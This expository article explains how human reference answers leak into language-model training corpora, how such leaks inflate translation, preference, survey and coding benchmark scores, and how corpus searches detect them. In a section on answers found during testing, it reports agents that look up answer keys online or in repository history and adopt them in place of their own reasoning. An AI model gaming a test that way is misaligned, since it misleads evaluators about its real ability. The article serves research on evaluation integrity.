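# Contamination of language model benchmarks by human reference answers in training data

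## Human reference answers and how they enter training data

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its developers train it on a very large amount of existing text, adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) after each batch so that its predictions match the real text slightly better. The training corpus is all the text they use, across every stage of training. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, each of which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

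Many scoring rules depend on a reference answer, which is something people wrote or did that a model's output is scored against or compared with. Examples include a translation, a bug fix, a doctor's reply and the responses to a survey. If the training corpus also contains the reference answer, a high score may reflect recall as well as ability. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the problem to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other after seeing the answers. Nobody could tell the two apart from their marks alone. Contamination usually means that the training corpus contains test material, whether or not this changed the score.

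Most companies keep their training corpora secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes everything it trains on, so its models give the clearest picture of what a corpus contains. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn largely from crawled sources. A second stage, midtraining, adds 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and a third adds long documents. In post-training, the developers train the model on examples of good responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the pretraining sources for the institute's earlier OLMo 2 models as filtered web pages, academic papers, mathematical pages and proofs, Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and openly licensed code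 from GitHub. Benchmark builders take reference answers from many of the same sources.

### Three uses of human material

The most familiar use of a reference answer is as an answer key, to judge whether a model's output is right or how closely it matches. In machine translation, each test item pairs a sentence with a human translation, and a program compares the model's translation with the human one. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) score models this way on the test sets of WMT, a yearly translation competition. They use BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words the two translations share.

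Other studies use a human comparator, where raters judge whether a human's answer or a model's is better. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) uses 195 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a public Reddit forum where verified physicians answer strangers' medical questions. ChatGPT answered the same questions, and health professionals read both replies in random order without knowing which was which. One questioner had swallowed a toothpick and asked about the risk of dying. The physician replied in a few lines that it had probably reached the intestines, that many people pass such things without trouble, and that the questioner should go to an emergency room if their stomach started to hurt. ChatGPT's reply was much longer and more soothing, and all three evaluators preferred it. Across the whole sample, evaluators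 preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 judgements.

Human response data are the recorded answers of many people, used to test whether a model responds as those people do. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built such a test, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked panels of Americans. For each question, they compared the probability the model gives each option with the percentage of respondents who chose it. Their measure accounts for the order of the options. If every respondent answered "A great deal", a model that puts all its probability on "A fair amount" scores closer to the public than one that puts it all on "Not at all". No option is correct, so a perfect score means only that the model's distribution matches the respondents'.

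### Routes into the training corpus

Benchmark builders often reuse human answers that are already on the web, because collecting new ones costs money. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, give the example of a test of whether a model can tell if an Amazon product review is favourable. The answer key is the reviewer's star rating, which appeared next to the review on the original page. Similarly, the r/AskDocs replies had been public since October 2022 when Ayers and colleagues ran their comparison that December. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, describe a less obvious case, a test of finding names in text that its makers derived from Wikipedia's links. A model trained on Wikipedia with its markup has already been trained on many of the correct name boundaries.

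Keeping a benchmark private does not prevent contamination if its items are drawn from published sources. Angulo and colleagues describe a private clinical-genomics benchmark whose makers release none of the items but write all of them from published case reports. Those reports are in ordinary web crawls, so the benchmark is contaminated from the day it is created. They add that questions about the future can have the same problem. If an item asks a model to predict which gene causes a disease, and the gene was discovered before the training cutoff (the date after which no text is supposed to have entered the corpus), the model can recall the answer.

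The second route begins when benchmark authors upload their test files so that others can repeat the evaluation. Crawlers collect the files, and other people copy them. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched GitHub for the problems in HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python exercises. Every problem appeared at least 43 times, with a median of 99, and many of the hits were exact duplicates from copies of the original project, so deleting one source achieves little. Sainz and colleagues recount that a bug in a filtering script let several benchmarks into GPT-3's training data, and that OpenAI had to give up testing GPT-4 on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, after parts of it were accidentally included in the training set.

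Some benchmark authors publish the questions and keep the answers on a private server. This helps, but Jacovi and colleagues note that a developer who finds the questions in a crawl may have new answers written for training, without knowing that the questions belong to a test.

Test items also spread a few at a time. Papers print sample questions with their answers, teachers put them into course notes, and programmers post worked solutions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups among the common sources. Jacovi and colleagues point to the demonstration examples that researchers place before a test question to show a model the format. The same few examples appear in paper after paper, so they recur across the web. Much of this material rewords the original. Filters that look for matching strings miss these semantic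 duplicates, which are equivalent to a test item but use different words. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that removing the exact questions can still leave paraphrases, solution fragments and discussion threads that lead to the same answer.

The remaining route is through the later stages of training, where the datasets are smaller but much closer in form to the tests. Developers now use existing models to write much of this data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that SmolTalk2, a public post-training collection, includes synthetic questions made from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. This is legitimate because SmolTalk2's makers used only GSM8K's training portion, which exists for that purpose. However, it gives the model a lot of practice in the test's style before it is tested.

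Matton and colleagues found that evol-instruct, a popular set of about 110,000 model-written programming tasks, contains many that are equivalent in meaning to HumanEval problems. Adding it to the training data of one of their own models raised the model's HumanEval score by 9% and its score on MBPP, a similar benchmark, by 2%, but did not change its score on a new set of problems they had commissioned. Test items may have leaked into evol-instruct through the model that wrote it. It is equally possible that the overlap arose by chance, because there are only so many short Python exercises and 110,000 attempts will cover most of them. Matton and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right, but under either one, training on evol-instruct can raise a model's HumanEval score without improving its performance on new problems.

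Contamination can pass from one model to another in this way, and Jacovi and colleagues propose treating any model trained on another model's output as at least as contaminated as that model. Testing a commercial model can also contaminate its successor, because the company receives the benchmark questions and may keep them, ask annotators to write good responses, and train the next version on both. Ettinger and colleagues describe a sign of contamination in midtraining data. When the data contained the evaluation itself, reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards raised scores as much as reinforcement learning with real ones, presumably because the model had already learned the answers and either kind of reward could elicit them.

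A few developers may include test items on purpose, but *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark design, treats contamination as likely even when developers act in good faith. Matton and colleagues observe that accidental and deliberate contamination have the same effect on the score.

### Question, answer, or both

These routes can expose a model to a test question, its reference answer, or both. Kocyigit and colleagues illustrate the format of their translation data with a short German–English item whose English side reads "Diego Cocca is good." Exposure is question-only if the corpus contains the German sentence but not the English one, as could happen when a crawler picks up a German website, and reference-only in the reverse case. In paired exposure, the two sentences appear together, so the model can learn that one answers the other. Kocyigit and colleagues also tested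 an intermediate case, with both sentences in the corpus as separate, unlabelled documents. In their experiments, paired exposure raised scores consistently, while either sentence alone had a smaller and less reliable effect.

The same distinction applies to the other uses of human material. A forum thread almost always gives paired exposure, since the doctor's reply sits directly under the patient's question. A survey questionnaire alone gives question-only exposure, while a published table of results that prints each question above the percentages gives paired exposure. Reference-only exposure is common in code. Many coding benchmarks ask a model to repair a real bug and use the human programmer's original fix, called the gold patch, as the answer key. Any later copy of that program contains the repaired code, usually without the bug report that prompted it.

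### Why exposure is not yet memorisation

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular training text or a particular fact from it. A model that has retained the fact "the answer is C" can answer a multiple-choice question without being able to recite it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets out several definitions. One counts a training passage as memorised if the model, given its opening, continues it word for word. Another allows the continuation to differ by a few edits. Counterfactual memorisation compares the model with another trained without the passage. This last definition is the closest to what matters for a benchmark, the exposure effect, which is the score a model gets minus the score it would have got without the test material in its training. The second score is almost never available for a commercial model, because obtaining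 it would take another training run.

A passage that appears only once in the corpus often has little lasting effect on the model. It shifts the parameters slightly, and the billions of tokens that come after it shift them again. Xiong and colleagues report that models seldom memorise text that occurs rarely, and that verbatim reproduction increases more than proportionally with the number of copies. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, cites attempts to tell training passages from unseen ones in Pythia, a family of open research models. These attempts did barely better than guessing, which suggests that most passages leave no detectable trace.

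*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that the Pythia models memorised some sequences despite very few occurrences, which matters here because a test item may occur only once. The most direct evidence comes from *Hubble* (2025), in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted test items in the training corpus, randomly assigning each item from 0 to 256 copies, and then trained models from scratch. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks. A given number of copies generally had a weaker effect in a corpus five times as large. Memorisation of items that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end.

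Today's corpora run to many trillions of tokens, which tends to dilute a stray test item, but Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorise from fewer copies. Their experiment cannot settle which effect is stronger at full scale, because their largest model had 8 billion parameters, well below the size of leading commercial systems. Finding a test item in a corpus therefore cannot by itself prove that the item affected the model's answer, a point that *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) stresses.

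In 2023, Sainz and colleagues argued that because the extent of contamination was unknown, researchers needed to measure it separately for each benchmark and keep a public register of cases, listing the model, the benchmark and the evidence. They also wanted to know whether the annotators' instructions, the raw text or the answers had leaked. Later findings on copies, timing and model size strengthen their case, because the same corpus can inflate the score on one benchmark without affecting the score on another.

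### Answers found during the test

Many current systems work as agents that can search the web or run programs during a test, so they can find the reference answer while taking it. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how one agent, Tongyi Deep Research, answered a medical question. It opened a page on the homework site Chegg that gave the answer, dropped its own reasoning and adopted what it had found. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark of medical exam questions, the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions could be retrieved from the web. The effect on total scores was modest, up to 4% across the benchmarks in the study. Agents can also find answers offline. Angulo and colleagues mention coding tests in which the project's version history, stored in the test environment, already contained the fix.

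This differs from contamination of the training corpus, although both can inflate the same score. The answer is available in the test environment, and the model may never have trained on it. Even a benchmark written after the training cutoff is vulnerable once its answers appear online. Angulo and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to check for this in every run by reading the record of what the agent searched and opened, because the same model on the same benchmark may find the answer one day but not the next. Cutting off the network blocks web searches, but the model can still use answers it memorised in training.

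## How a leaked reference changes different kinds of score

The exposure effect depends on the score a model would have got without the test material, which nobody can observe for a model that trained on it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. For the same reason, nobody can know exactly what a drug did for one patient, who cannot both take it and not take it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to language models, with training on a passage as the treatment and the model's later ability to predict that passage as the outcome.

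The usual way around the problem is to compare groups. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measures counterfactual memorisation using many models trained on random subsets of the same data. For a given passage, it compares the average performance of the models that trained on it with the average of those that did not. Lesci and colleagues point out that this describes a type of model rather than any single finished one. They instead study one model, using copies saved during training. They measure how much its performance on a batch of text changes after it trains on that batch, then subtract the change over the same period on text it never trained on. This works if performance on the two sets of text would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It also requires the saved copies, which companies seldom release.

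### Exposure without a change in score

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, argues that most methods of detecting contamination address only whether a model trained on a reference answer, not whether this changed its score. Singh measures the change in score directly by controlling which test items a model trains on, and finds gains of roughly 3 to 11 percentage points.

Exposure may leave a score unchanged because the model would have answered correctly anyway, or because the effect is too weak to change its answer. For example, training on a multiple-choice item might raise the probability a model gives the correct option from 20% to 30%, while a wrong option stays at 40%. The model has retained something, but it still picks the wrong option, so its score stays the same.

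*Data Contamination* (Magar and Schwartz, 2022) found experimentally that how much a model memorises test labels can differ from how much its score benefits. The study trained BERT, an early and small language model, on Wikipedia mixed with labelled test items, then trained it further on the task itself. In one run, BERT filled in the correct label 15 percentage points more often for items it had seen than for new ones, but its advantage on the task was under 1 point. When the test items came early in training, the advantage on the task was larger than the measured memorisation, so a test for memorised labels can also miss a real effect.

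Larger models show a similar separation, although the evidence is less direct. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) estimated that 52% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia, was contaminated, but that this had virtually no effect on the score. It estimated high contamination and a large gain for PiQA and HellaSwag, two tests of common sense.

The effect of contamination can also change during training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared contaminated and clean versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The contaminated version's lead on school mathematics problems rose sharply when it trained on the test items, then disappeared as training continued on other text, but further training on the task could bring it back. The model still contained the information even when its score showed no lead, so an effect measured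 at one stage of training may not hold at the next.

### Right-or-wrong answers

When each answer is simply right or wrong, the effect on the total score follows from a short formula:

inflation = share of items leaked × (accuracy on them with exposure − accuracy on them without)

In an invented benchmark of 500 questions, 150 have leaked. Without exposure, the model would get 60% of both the leaked and the other questions right, or 300 in total. With exposure, it gets 90% of the leaked questions right (135) and still gets 60% of the other 350 right (210), for a total of 345, or 69%. The formula gives the same 9-point gain, since 30% of the questions leaked and accuracy on them rose by 30 points (0.3 × 30 = 9).

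Inflation of this size can change a ranking. A second model with no exposure and a true accuracy of 65% would score 4 points below the first, despite being 5 points more accurate. Under the formula, a strong model can gain less from the leak. If the first model's true accuracy were 90%, even perfect recall of the answers to the 150 leaked questions could add only 3 points.

Researchers can't observe the model's accuracy without exposure, so they have to use a substitute. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) use the model's score on the questions that have no match in the training corpus. They subtract this from its score on the whole benchmark and call the result the estimated performance gain. In the invented example, the estimate of 69 minus 60 is exactly right because, without exposure, the model would have scored the same on the leaked questions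 as on the others. The estimate is wrong if the leaked questions were harder or easier to begin with, which is why Singh and colleagues describe such estimates as correlational.

Missed leaks also distort the estimate. If the search finds only 100 of the 150 leaked questions, the other 50 stay in the supposedly clean set and raise its score to 63.75%. The estimated inflation then falls to 5.25 points, although the true inflation is still 9 points.

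### Scores for matching the reference's wording

Translations and summaries are rarely just right or wrong, so their scores usually depend on overlap with a human reference. BLEU, the standard measure for translation, finds the share of the model's word runs that also appear in the reference, separately for runs of one, two, three and four words. It combines the four shares into one number between 0 and 100, with a penalty for translations that are too short. ROUGE, a family of measures used mostly for summaries, mainly finds the share of the reference's words or word runs that appear in the model's text.

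Both measures reward the reference's particular wording, so a good translation may score only 35 because the reference translator chose different words. A model that repeats the reference scores 100. If a model that averages 35 starts repeating the reference for 10% of the sentences, its average rises to 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 100, or 41.5. The extra 6.5 points would look like a substantial advance. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found differences of up to 1.8 points between common ways of calculating BLEU, and considered that enough to make scores from different papers impossible to compare directly. Yet the translations might be no better than before, since the ones that scored 35 could have been just as accurate as the reference.

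This calculation averages the scores of separate sentences. BLEU normally adds up the matches across the whole test set and divides by the total number of word runs, so long sentences count for more. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, checked 345 papers and found only one that averaged BLEU sentence by sentence.

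BLEU pools word matches across the whole test set, so long leaked references inflate the score more than short ones. Consider a simplified BLEU that counts only single words. Suppose that the model repeats the leaked reference for 10% of the sentences and matches 35% of the words in the others, which are 20 words long. The pooled score is 38.4 if the repeated sentences have 10 words each, and 46.8 if they have 40.

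### Competing with a remembered answer

Exposure to human reference answers can lower a model's score when raters compare its answers with those references, because a copied answer can only tie. Suppose raters prefer a model's answers to the human ones in 80% of pairs, roughly the rate that Ayers and colleagues found for medical replies. If the model has memorised the human answers to 30% of the questions and repeats them, raters cannot choose between the identical replies, so the researchers split those ties evenly. The model then wins 80% of the remaining 70% of pairs and half of the copied 30%, for a total of 71%, which is 9 points lower than without contamination.

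A model that has memorized a human answer may also improve on it. It could keep the doctor's advice about the swallowed toothpick, explain it more fully and add some reassurance. If raters prefer these improved versions 90% of the time, the total rises to 83%. The raters couldn't tell that the model's answer was based on the human answer they were comparing it with.

These figures fit the earlier formula if accuracy is replaced by the rate at which raters prefer the model. Copying pulls that rate towards 50%, so it lowers the rate for a model that would otherwise win most comparisons and raises it for one that would lose most of them. The effects of copying some remembered answers and improving on others can also cancel out. If the model copied a quarter of them and improved on the rest, its preference rate would still be 80%, although recall had shaped almost a third of its answers. An unchanged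 preference rate is therefore weak evidence that exposure did not matter.

### Recalled survey results

With human response data, a leaked reference can make recall look like an understanding of how people think. Suppose a model predicts how the public answered 100 survey questions, and its predictions are off by an average of 15 percentage points. If the results for 40 of those questions are then added to its training data and it recalls them to within 1 point, its average error falls to 9.4 points. The model appears to simulate the public much better, but its average error on questions no pollster has asked is still 15 points.

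Most researchers who simulate respondents care about new questions, since they can look up the answers to old ones. In *Large Language Models*, the economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) note that psychologists and economists have repeatedly described famous results such as the Allais paradox, in which many people choose inconsistently across a set of gambles. A model can reproduce such a result by memorising the descriptions. Ludwig and colleagues therefore want to know whether models can predict how people behave in new experiments.

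Memorising a reference answer improves a model's score only if the memorised information shows up in the output that the test measures. OpinionQA, the survey test by Santurkar and colleagues, scores the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. A model might have memorised the sentence "62% chose the first option" and still put nearly all its probability on that option, since it was the most popular answer. The model would then look like a poor simulation even though it had memorised the correct figure. If the researcher instead asked it to state the percentages, it would score almost perfectly.

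### When recall is part of the ability

Medical students work through old exam papers and translators read published translations without being penalized, so it may seem unfair to treat a model differently for having seen reference answers.

Whether this is a good objection depends on what the score is meant to measure. If a test question is about the standard dose of a drug, users want recall, and it doesn't matter whether the model learned the dose from a textbook or a leaked answer key. Most benchmarks, however, use their questions to stand for many others. A coding benchmark uses bugs that programmers fixed years ago because success on them should predict success on new ones, and a memorised fix doesn't predict that. The comparison with students supports this point, because students revise from old papers but sit a new one, and their marks would also be unreliable if the examiners reused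 last year's paper.

A model may learn something general from leaked questions, just as students learn methods from past exam papers. Suppose that in the invented benchmark above, training on the 150 leaked questions also raised the model's accuracy on all other questions of that type from 60% to 62%. Its score would be 70.4%, and 2 of the extra 10.4 points would carry over to new questions. The exposure effect includes this general improvement as well as memorisation.

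Landgrebe and Smith (2026) are much more sceptical of benchmarks, as part of their argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that machines can never reach general intelligence. They hold that a leaked test measures interpolation within known data rather than adaptation to new conditions. Yet they accept that an inflated score does not show that the model lacks the ability. In the invented example, the model would have answered 300 of the 500 questions correctly without any exposure.

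Even a pure test of knowledge can give a misleading score if its questions are unrepresentative. A set of 500 medical facts is usually meant to represent a much larger body of medical knowledge. If the training corpus contained all 500 as questions with answers but only a few of the other facts in that form, the score would overstate how well the model can answer questions about medicine as a whole.

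### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig and colleagues state this idea as an exact condition, which they call "no training leakage". They imagine a researcher who collects a sample of texts, has a model predict an outcome from each one, and calculates the model's average error. They then ask when this average matches the model's average error across all the texts the researcher wants to draw conclusions about.

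The answer depends on two probabilities for each text. Let p be the probability that the text has the training status it really has, either in the corpus or outside it, as judged by someone who does not know which texts the researcher collected. Let p′ be the same probability once that person learns that the researcher collected this text. The condition is:

expected total, over the collected texts, of (p′/p − 1) × error = 0

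If knowing that a text is in the sample tells us nothing about whether the model trained on it, p′ equals p and every term is zero. The total can also be zero if exposure is unrelated to how well the model performs. The formal condition allows the two datasets to overlap, as long as the sample is not more exposed than the population in a way that affects the error. This is weaker than the requirement in the paper's introduction, which is no overlap. Ludwig and colleagues compare a violation to omitted variable bias, the mistake of attributing to one cause the effect of another that the analysis left out. Here the researcher attributes an effect of the training data to the model's predictive skill.

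In one of their examples, a researcher has every economics paper from 2000 to 2020, draws some at random and asks a model to predict their citation counts from the abstracts. The model may have trained on many of these papers, but the condition still holds because the random draw doesn't depend on what the developer put in the corpus.

The same logic applies to the invented score of 69%. Suppose the 500 questions were a random sample from a pool of 10,000 old bug reports, 30% of which had leaked. The score would then be a fair estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool, recall included, but it would be 9 points too high as an estimate for bug reports that users will file next month. The researcher therefore has to name the population before using the condition to decide whether recall is legitimate. The condition holds automatically for confidential documents that were never public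 and for texts that appeared after the developer released the model's final parameters.

Ludwig and colleagues also looked for leakage in practice. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked whether each had passed. It was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. When they gave it only the first half of each description, it completed 344 of them word for word. When they also told it to ignore anything after the date of the bill, it still completed 330.

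Their figures do not establish their conclusion that leakage explains the accurate predictions. Only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% passed the Senate, so always answering "failed" would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o. The completions also show memorisation of the bills' descriptions, which were the questions in this test, and not of whether the bills passed. They are strong evidence that the model had seen the questions, but how much this affected its predictions, if at all, remains unknown.

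## Searching training corpora for reference answers

Anyone with access to a training corpus can search it for a benchmark's reference answers. A search can show directly that a text was in the corpus, which no test of the finished model can do. However, researchers have to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match, and for some benchmarks that decision determines whether they find almost no contamination or find it in most items.

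### How a search works

The first step is to remove trivial differences that could hide a match. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an openly released training dataset, gives a typical procedure. Its developers convert all the benchmark text to lower case and delete very common words. They then split each test item into overlapping runs of 13 words, called 13-grams (n-grams for any length n). They discard runs that are just standard exam instructions or that also occur in the benchmark's own training portion.

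The next step is to look up these n-grams in the corpus. The corpus is far too large to read through again for every test item, so most developers index the benchmark's n-grams and check the whole corpus against that index once. Ettinger and colleagues save time by checking each document only at regular intervals. If they find a match, they examine the text on either side to see how far it extends. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexes the corpus instead of the benchmark. One computer needed 50 days to index 46 terabytes of text, but researchers can now look up any phrase from a new benchmark in seconds.

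Finally, researchers set a threshold for how much of an item must match. Suppose a benchmark of news summaries contains this invented reference answer: "The council has approved plans to build forty new homes next to the old railway station." A page in the corpus contains the same sentence, but with "rejected" in place of "approved". The sentence has 16 words and therefore nine 8-grams. Five of them match the page, and the other four don't because they include "approved". Every 13-gram in the sentence includes "approved", so none of them match.

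| Length of run | Runs in the sentence | Runs that match | Threshold: any match | Threshold: 50% | Threshold: 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 words | 14 | 11 (79%) | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| 8 words | 9 | 5 (56%) | flagged | flagged | clean |
| 13 words | 4 | 0 (0%) | clean | clean | clean |

The result also depends on whether researchers count matching n-grams or the words inside them. Singh and colleagues compare both kinds of method. The five matching 8-grams cover 12 of the sentence's 16 words, or 75%, so a search that counts words would flag the sentence even at the 70% threshold.

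It is hard to say which verdict is right. A model that memorised the page would score well on a measure of word overlap such as ROUGE, but its summary would be false. Short matches cause another problem in a real corpus, because phrases such as "plans to build" and "the old railway station" appear on many pages. Most of a sentence can therefore match even if no single page resembles it. Singh and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only the longest continuous match.

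The number of consecutive tokens required for a match makes a large difference to the results. Singh and colleagues searched the training corpus of Llama 1, an early Meta model, for items from PiQA. They found at least one match for 67.9% of the items when they required 8 consecutive tokens, but for only 33.8% when they required 10.

### Early audits: C4 and GPT-3

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) searched for human reference answers in C4, a collection of 156 billion tokens of English web text from April 2019 that Google had used to train its T5 models. They looked for exact copies of the target outputs people had written, ignoring only differences in capitalization and punctuation.

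The share of reference answers found in C4 varied widely. XSum pairs news articles with one-sentence summaries, and C4 contained 1,756 of its 11,334 test summaries (15.49%). TIFU pairs Reddit posts with short and long summaries. C4 contained 24.88% of the short summaries but only 1.87% of the long ones. It also contained 3.72% of the reference biographies in WikiBio, which asks models to write a biography from a table of facts.

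Short texts matched more often, probably in part because of the method. A single changed word prevents an exact match, and a longer text has more words that someone could change. Generic short texts can also match by coincidence, but this is unlikely for the XSum matches that Dodge and colleagues print. One reports that the Rugby Football League had ratified a consortium's takeover of the Bradford Bulls, and two people would hardly write the same sentence about that independently.

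Dodge and colleagues classify these matches as cases where both the input and the answer leaked, but they searched only for the answers, so their counts don't show whether the inputs leaked too. For XSum, the two probably leaked together, because each summary came from the top of the news article it summarises, and a crawler would normally collect the whole page.

Dodge and colleagues also searched C4 for the inputs of several classification tests. In one of these, QNLI, a model has to decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions. Many such tests were on GitHub with their answer keys, but they searched the unfiltered web crawl for phrases from the tests and found no copies of the datasets.

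OpenAI had audited GPT-3's training data a year earlier, after the filtering bug that let several benchmarks through. It flagged any test item that shared a 13-gram with the corpus, including more than 90% of the items in three reading comprehension tests. Its researchers inspected some of these matches, and in each case the corpus contained the passage but not the questions and answers. They also flagged 25% of a German–English translation test. The matches they inspected were all in one language, mostly fragments of news stories, and none paired a German sentence with its English translation.

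A high match rate may only mean that a benchmark's creators took their passages from the web, so XSum's much lower rate is stronger evidence of leaked reference answers than the 90% for reading comprehension.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used a stricter rule for test items with several parts, counting an item as contaminated only if all of its input fields, such as a passage and a question, appeared in the same document. This excludes matches pieced together from unrelated pages. But the answer is not an input field, so a match does not show whether the reference answer was in the corpus.

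### Newer and larger corpora

Xu and colleagues searched much more text, including DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte collection of filtered web pages. They cut each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and looked for exact copies. They call an item "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occur in the corpus. In a sample of 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, 27.7% were dirty in DCLM-baseline. For ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the rate was 32.6% in DCLM-baseline and 1.4% in the Pile, an older and smaller corpus.

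Xu and colleagues based the "dirty" label on searches for the question or, in reading tests, the passage. They did not search for answers, because an answer such as "C" or "12" is too short to identify an item. SQuAD, a reading test with passages from Wikipedia, had the highest rate of dirty items in DCLM-baseline, at 40.1%. As with GPT-3, this may only mean that the corpus contained the passages.

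GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, checked whether the answers had leaked too, using about 850 characters of text around one match for each dirty item. In DCLM-baseline, it classified 82.6% of the dirty items as appearing with the correct answer in the same form as in the benchmark, and 10.9% as appearing without any answer. In a web crawl from early 2025, the figures were 58% and 30.2%.

These percentages combine all the benchmarks, so the number of leaked MMLU answers can't be worked out from them. The model was also given only one short excerpt for each item, so it would have missed an answer key printed at the end of a long quiz. Some copies have wrong answers. The main source of dirty GSM8K questions in the 2025 crawl was a dataset for testing whether models can spot mistakes, which includes the questions with faulty solutions. Memorising those solutions would not help a model on GSM8K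 and might lower its score.

Searching only for questions is a particular weakness with coding benchmarks. In SWE-bench, models must fix real bugs in open-source software, and the reference answers are the gold patches. Xu and colleagues found none of its 500 items dirty in DCLM-baseline, but they searched for the bug reports, not the repaired code. HumanEval had no dirty items in that corpus either, but Matton and colleagues found every HumanEval problem dozens of times on GitHub. Developers usually train models on large code collections as well as web pages, so searching web pages covers only part of the training data.

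*K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open-source models, reports a wider search. The developers pretrained most of the models on 22 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and synthetic data, and scanned all their data for test items. They divided each item into a question, an answer and, if it had one, a passage, so that a document containing the whole item scored higher than one containing only the question. They also gave more weight to rare n-grams. They deleted any document that scored at least 0.85 out of 1.

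At the time of the report, they had deleted 88,625 documents with 197,149 matches to the benchmarks on which they report results. MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 84.6% of the matches. None were to GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, or to the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

*K2-Horizon* describes contamination as rare, because even in the worst-affected dataset only 0.026% of documents matched. This is compatible with the 27.7% that Xu and colleagues found for MMLU, which is a share of test items, not documents. If 1,000 documents in a corpus of 10 million each contain a different question from a 1,000-question benchmark, the entire benchmark has leaked even though only 0.01% of the documents match.

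### Do models score higher on flagged items?

Singh and colleagues calculated the estimated performance gain for seven models on 13 benchmarks. This gain is a model's score on the whole benchmark minus its score on the unflagged items. The largest Llama 1 model had a gain of about 18 points on HumanEval and 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The smaller and weaker Pythia models had gains of roughly 2 to 8 points.

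High overlap sometimes brought no measurable gain. Singh and colleagues found matches for up to about half of the items in COPA and SIQA, two tests of common sense, but no measurable benefit for any model. Their loosest settings flagged up to about 90% of the items in some mathematics and coding benchmarks, again with no gain for the Pythia models. They treat such matches as false positives, but acknowledge that the Pythia models may have been too weak to benefit from real leaks. Meta's audit of Llama 3 also found high overlap but almost no gain on Natural Questions.

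The largest gains warrant some caution, because Singh and colleagues chose the threshold for each model and benchmark that made the gain most statistically significant. Many of these thresholds were very low. For the largest Llama 1 model, for example, they counted a Big Bench Hard item as contaminated if its longest match covered more than 5% of its tokens.

One GSM8K question is about how many wheels Henry needs to assemble 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles. Its longest match in the corpus was a phrase about 73 motorcycles and a different number of cars. Of the four Llama 1 models, only the two largest answered the question correctly. Singh and colleagues think such a match is unlikely to be a false positive, but a few shared words are much weaker evidence than a copy of the question with its solution.

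Choosing the threshold by its effect on the score can also pick out easy items instead of leaked ones. Well-known facts appear on more web pages, so a search is more likely to flag questions about them, and a model is more likely to have learned the answers from ordinary text. Suppose a search flags half of a benchmark, and a model that has memorised none of the items gets 70% of the flagged ones right and 60% of the others. Its total score is 65%, so the estimated gain is 5 points even though the exposure effect is zero. If the flagged items were harder, the estimate would be too low and could hide a real effect.

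When OpenAI audited GPT-3, it flagged 29% of PiQA as possibly contaminated, and GPT-3's score was 3 points lower on the remaining items. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. OpenAI therefore suspected that the flagged items were easier, perhaps because the people who wrote the benchmark had copied them from web pages. It couldn't prove this, so it marked its PiQA results with an asterisk.

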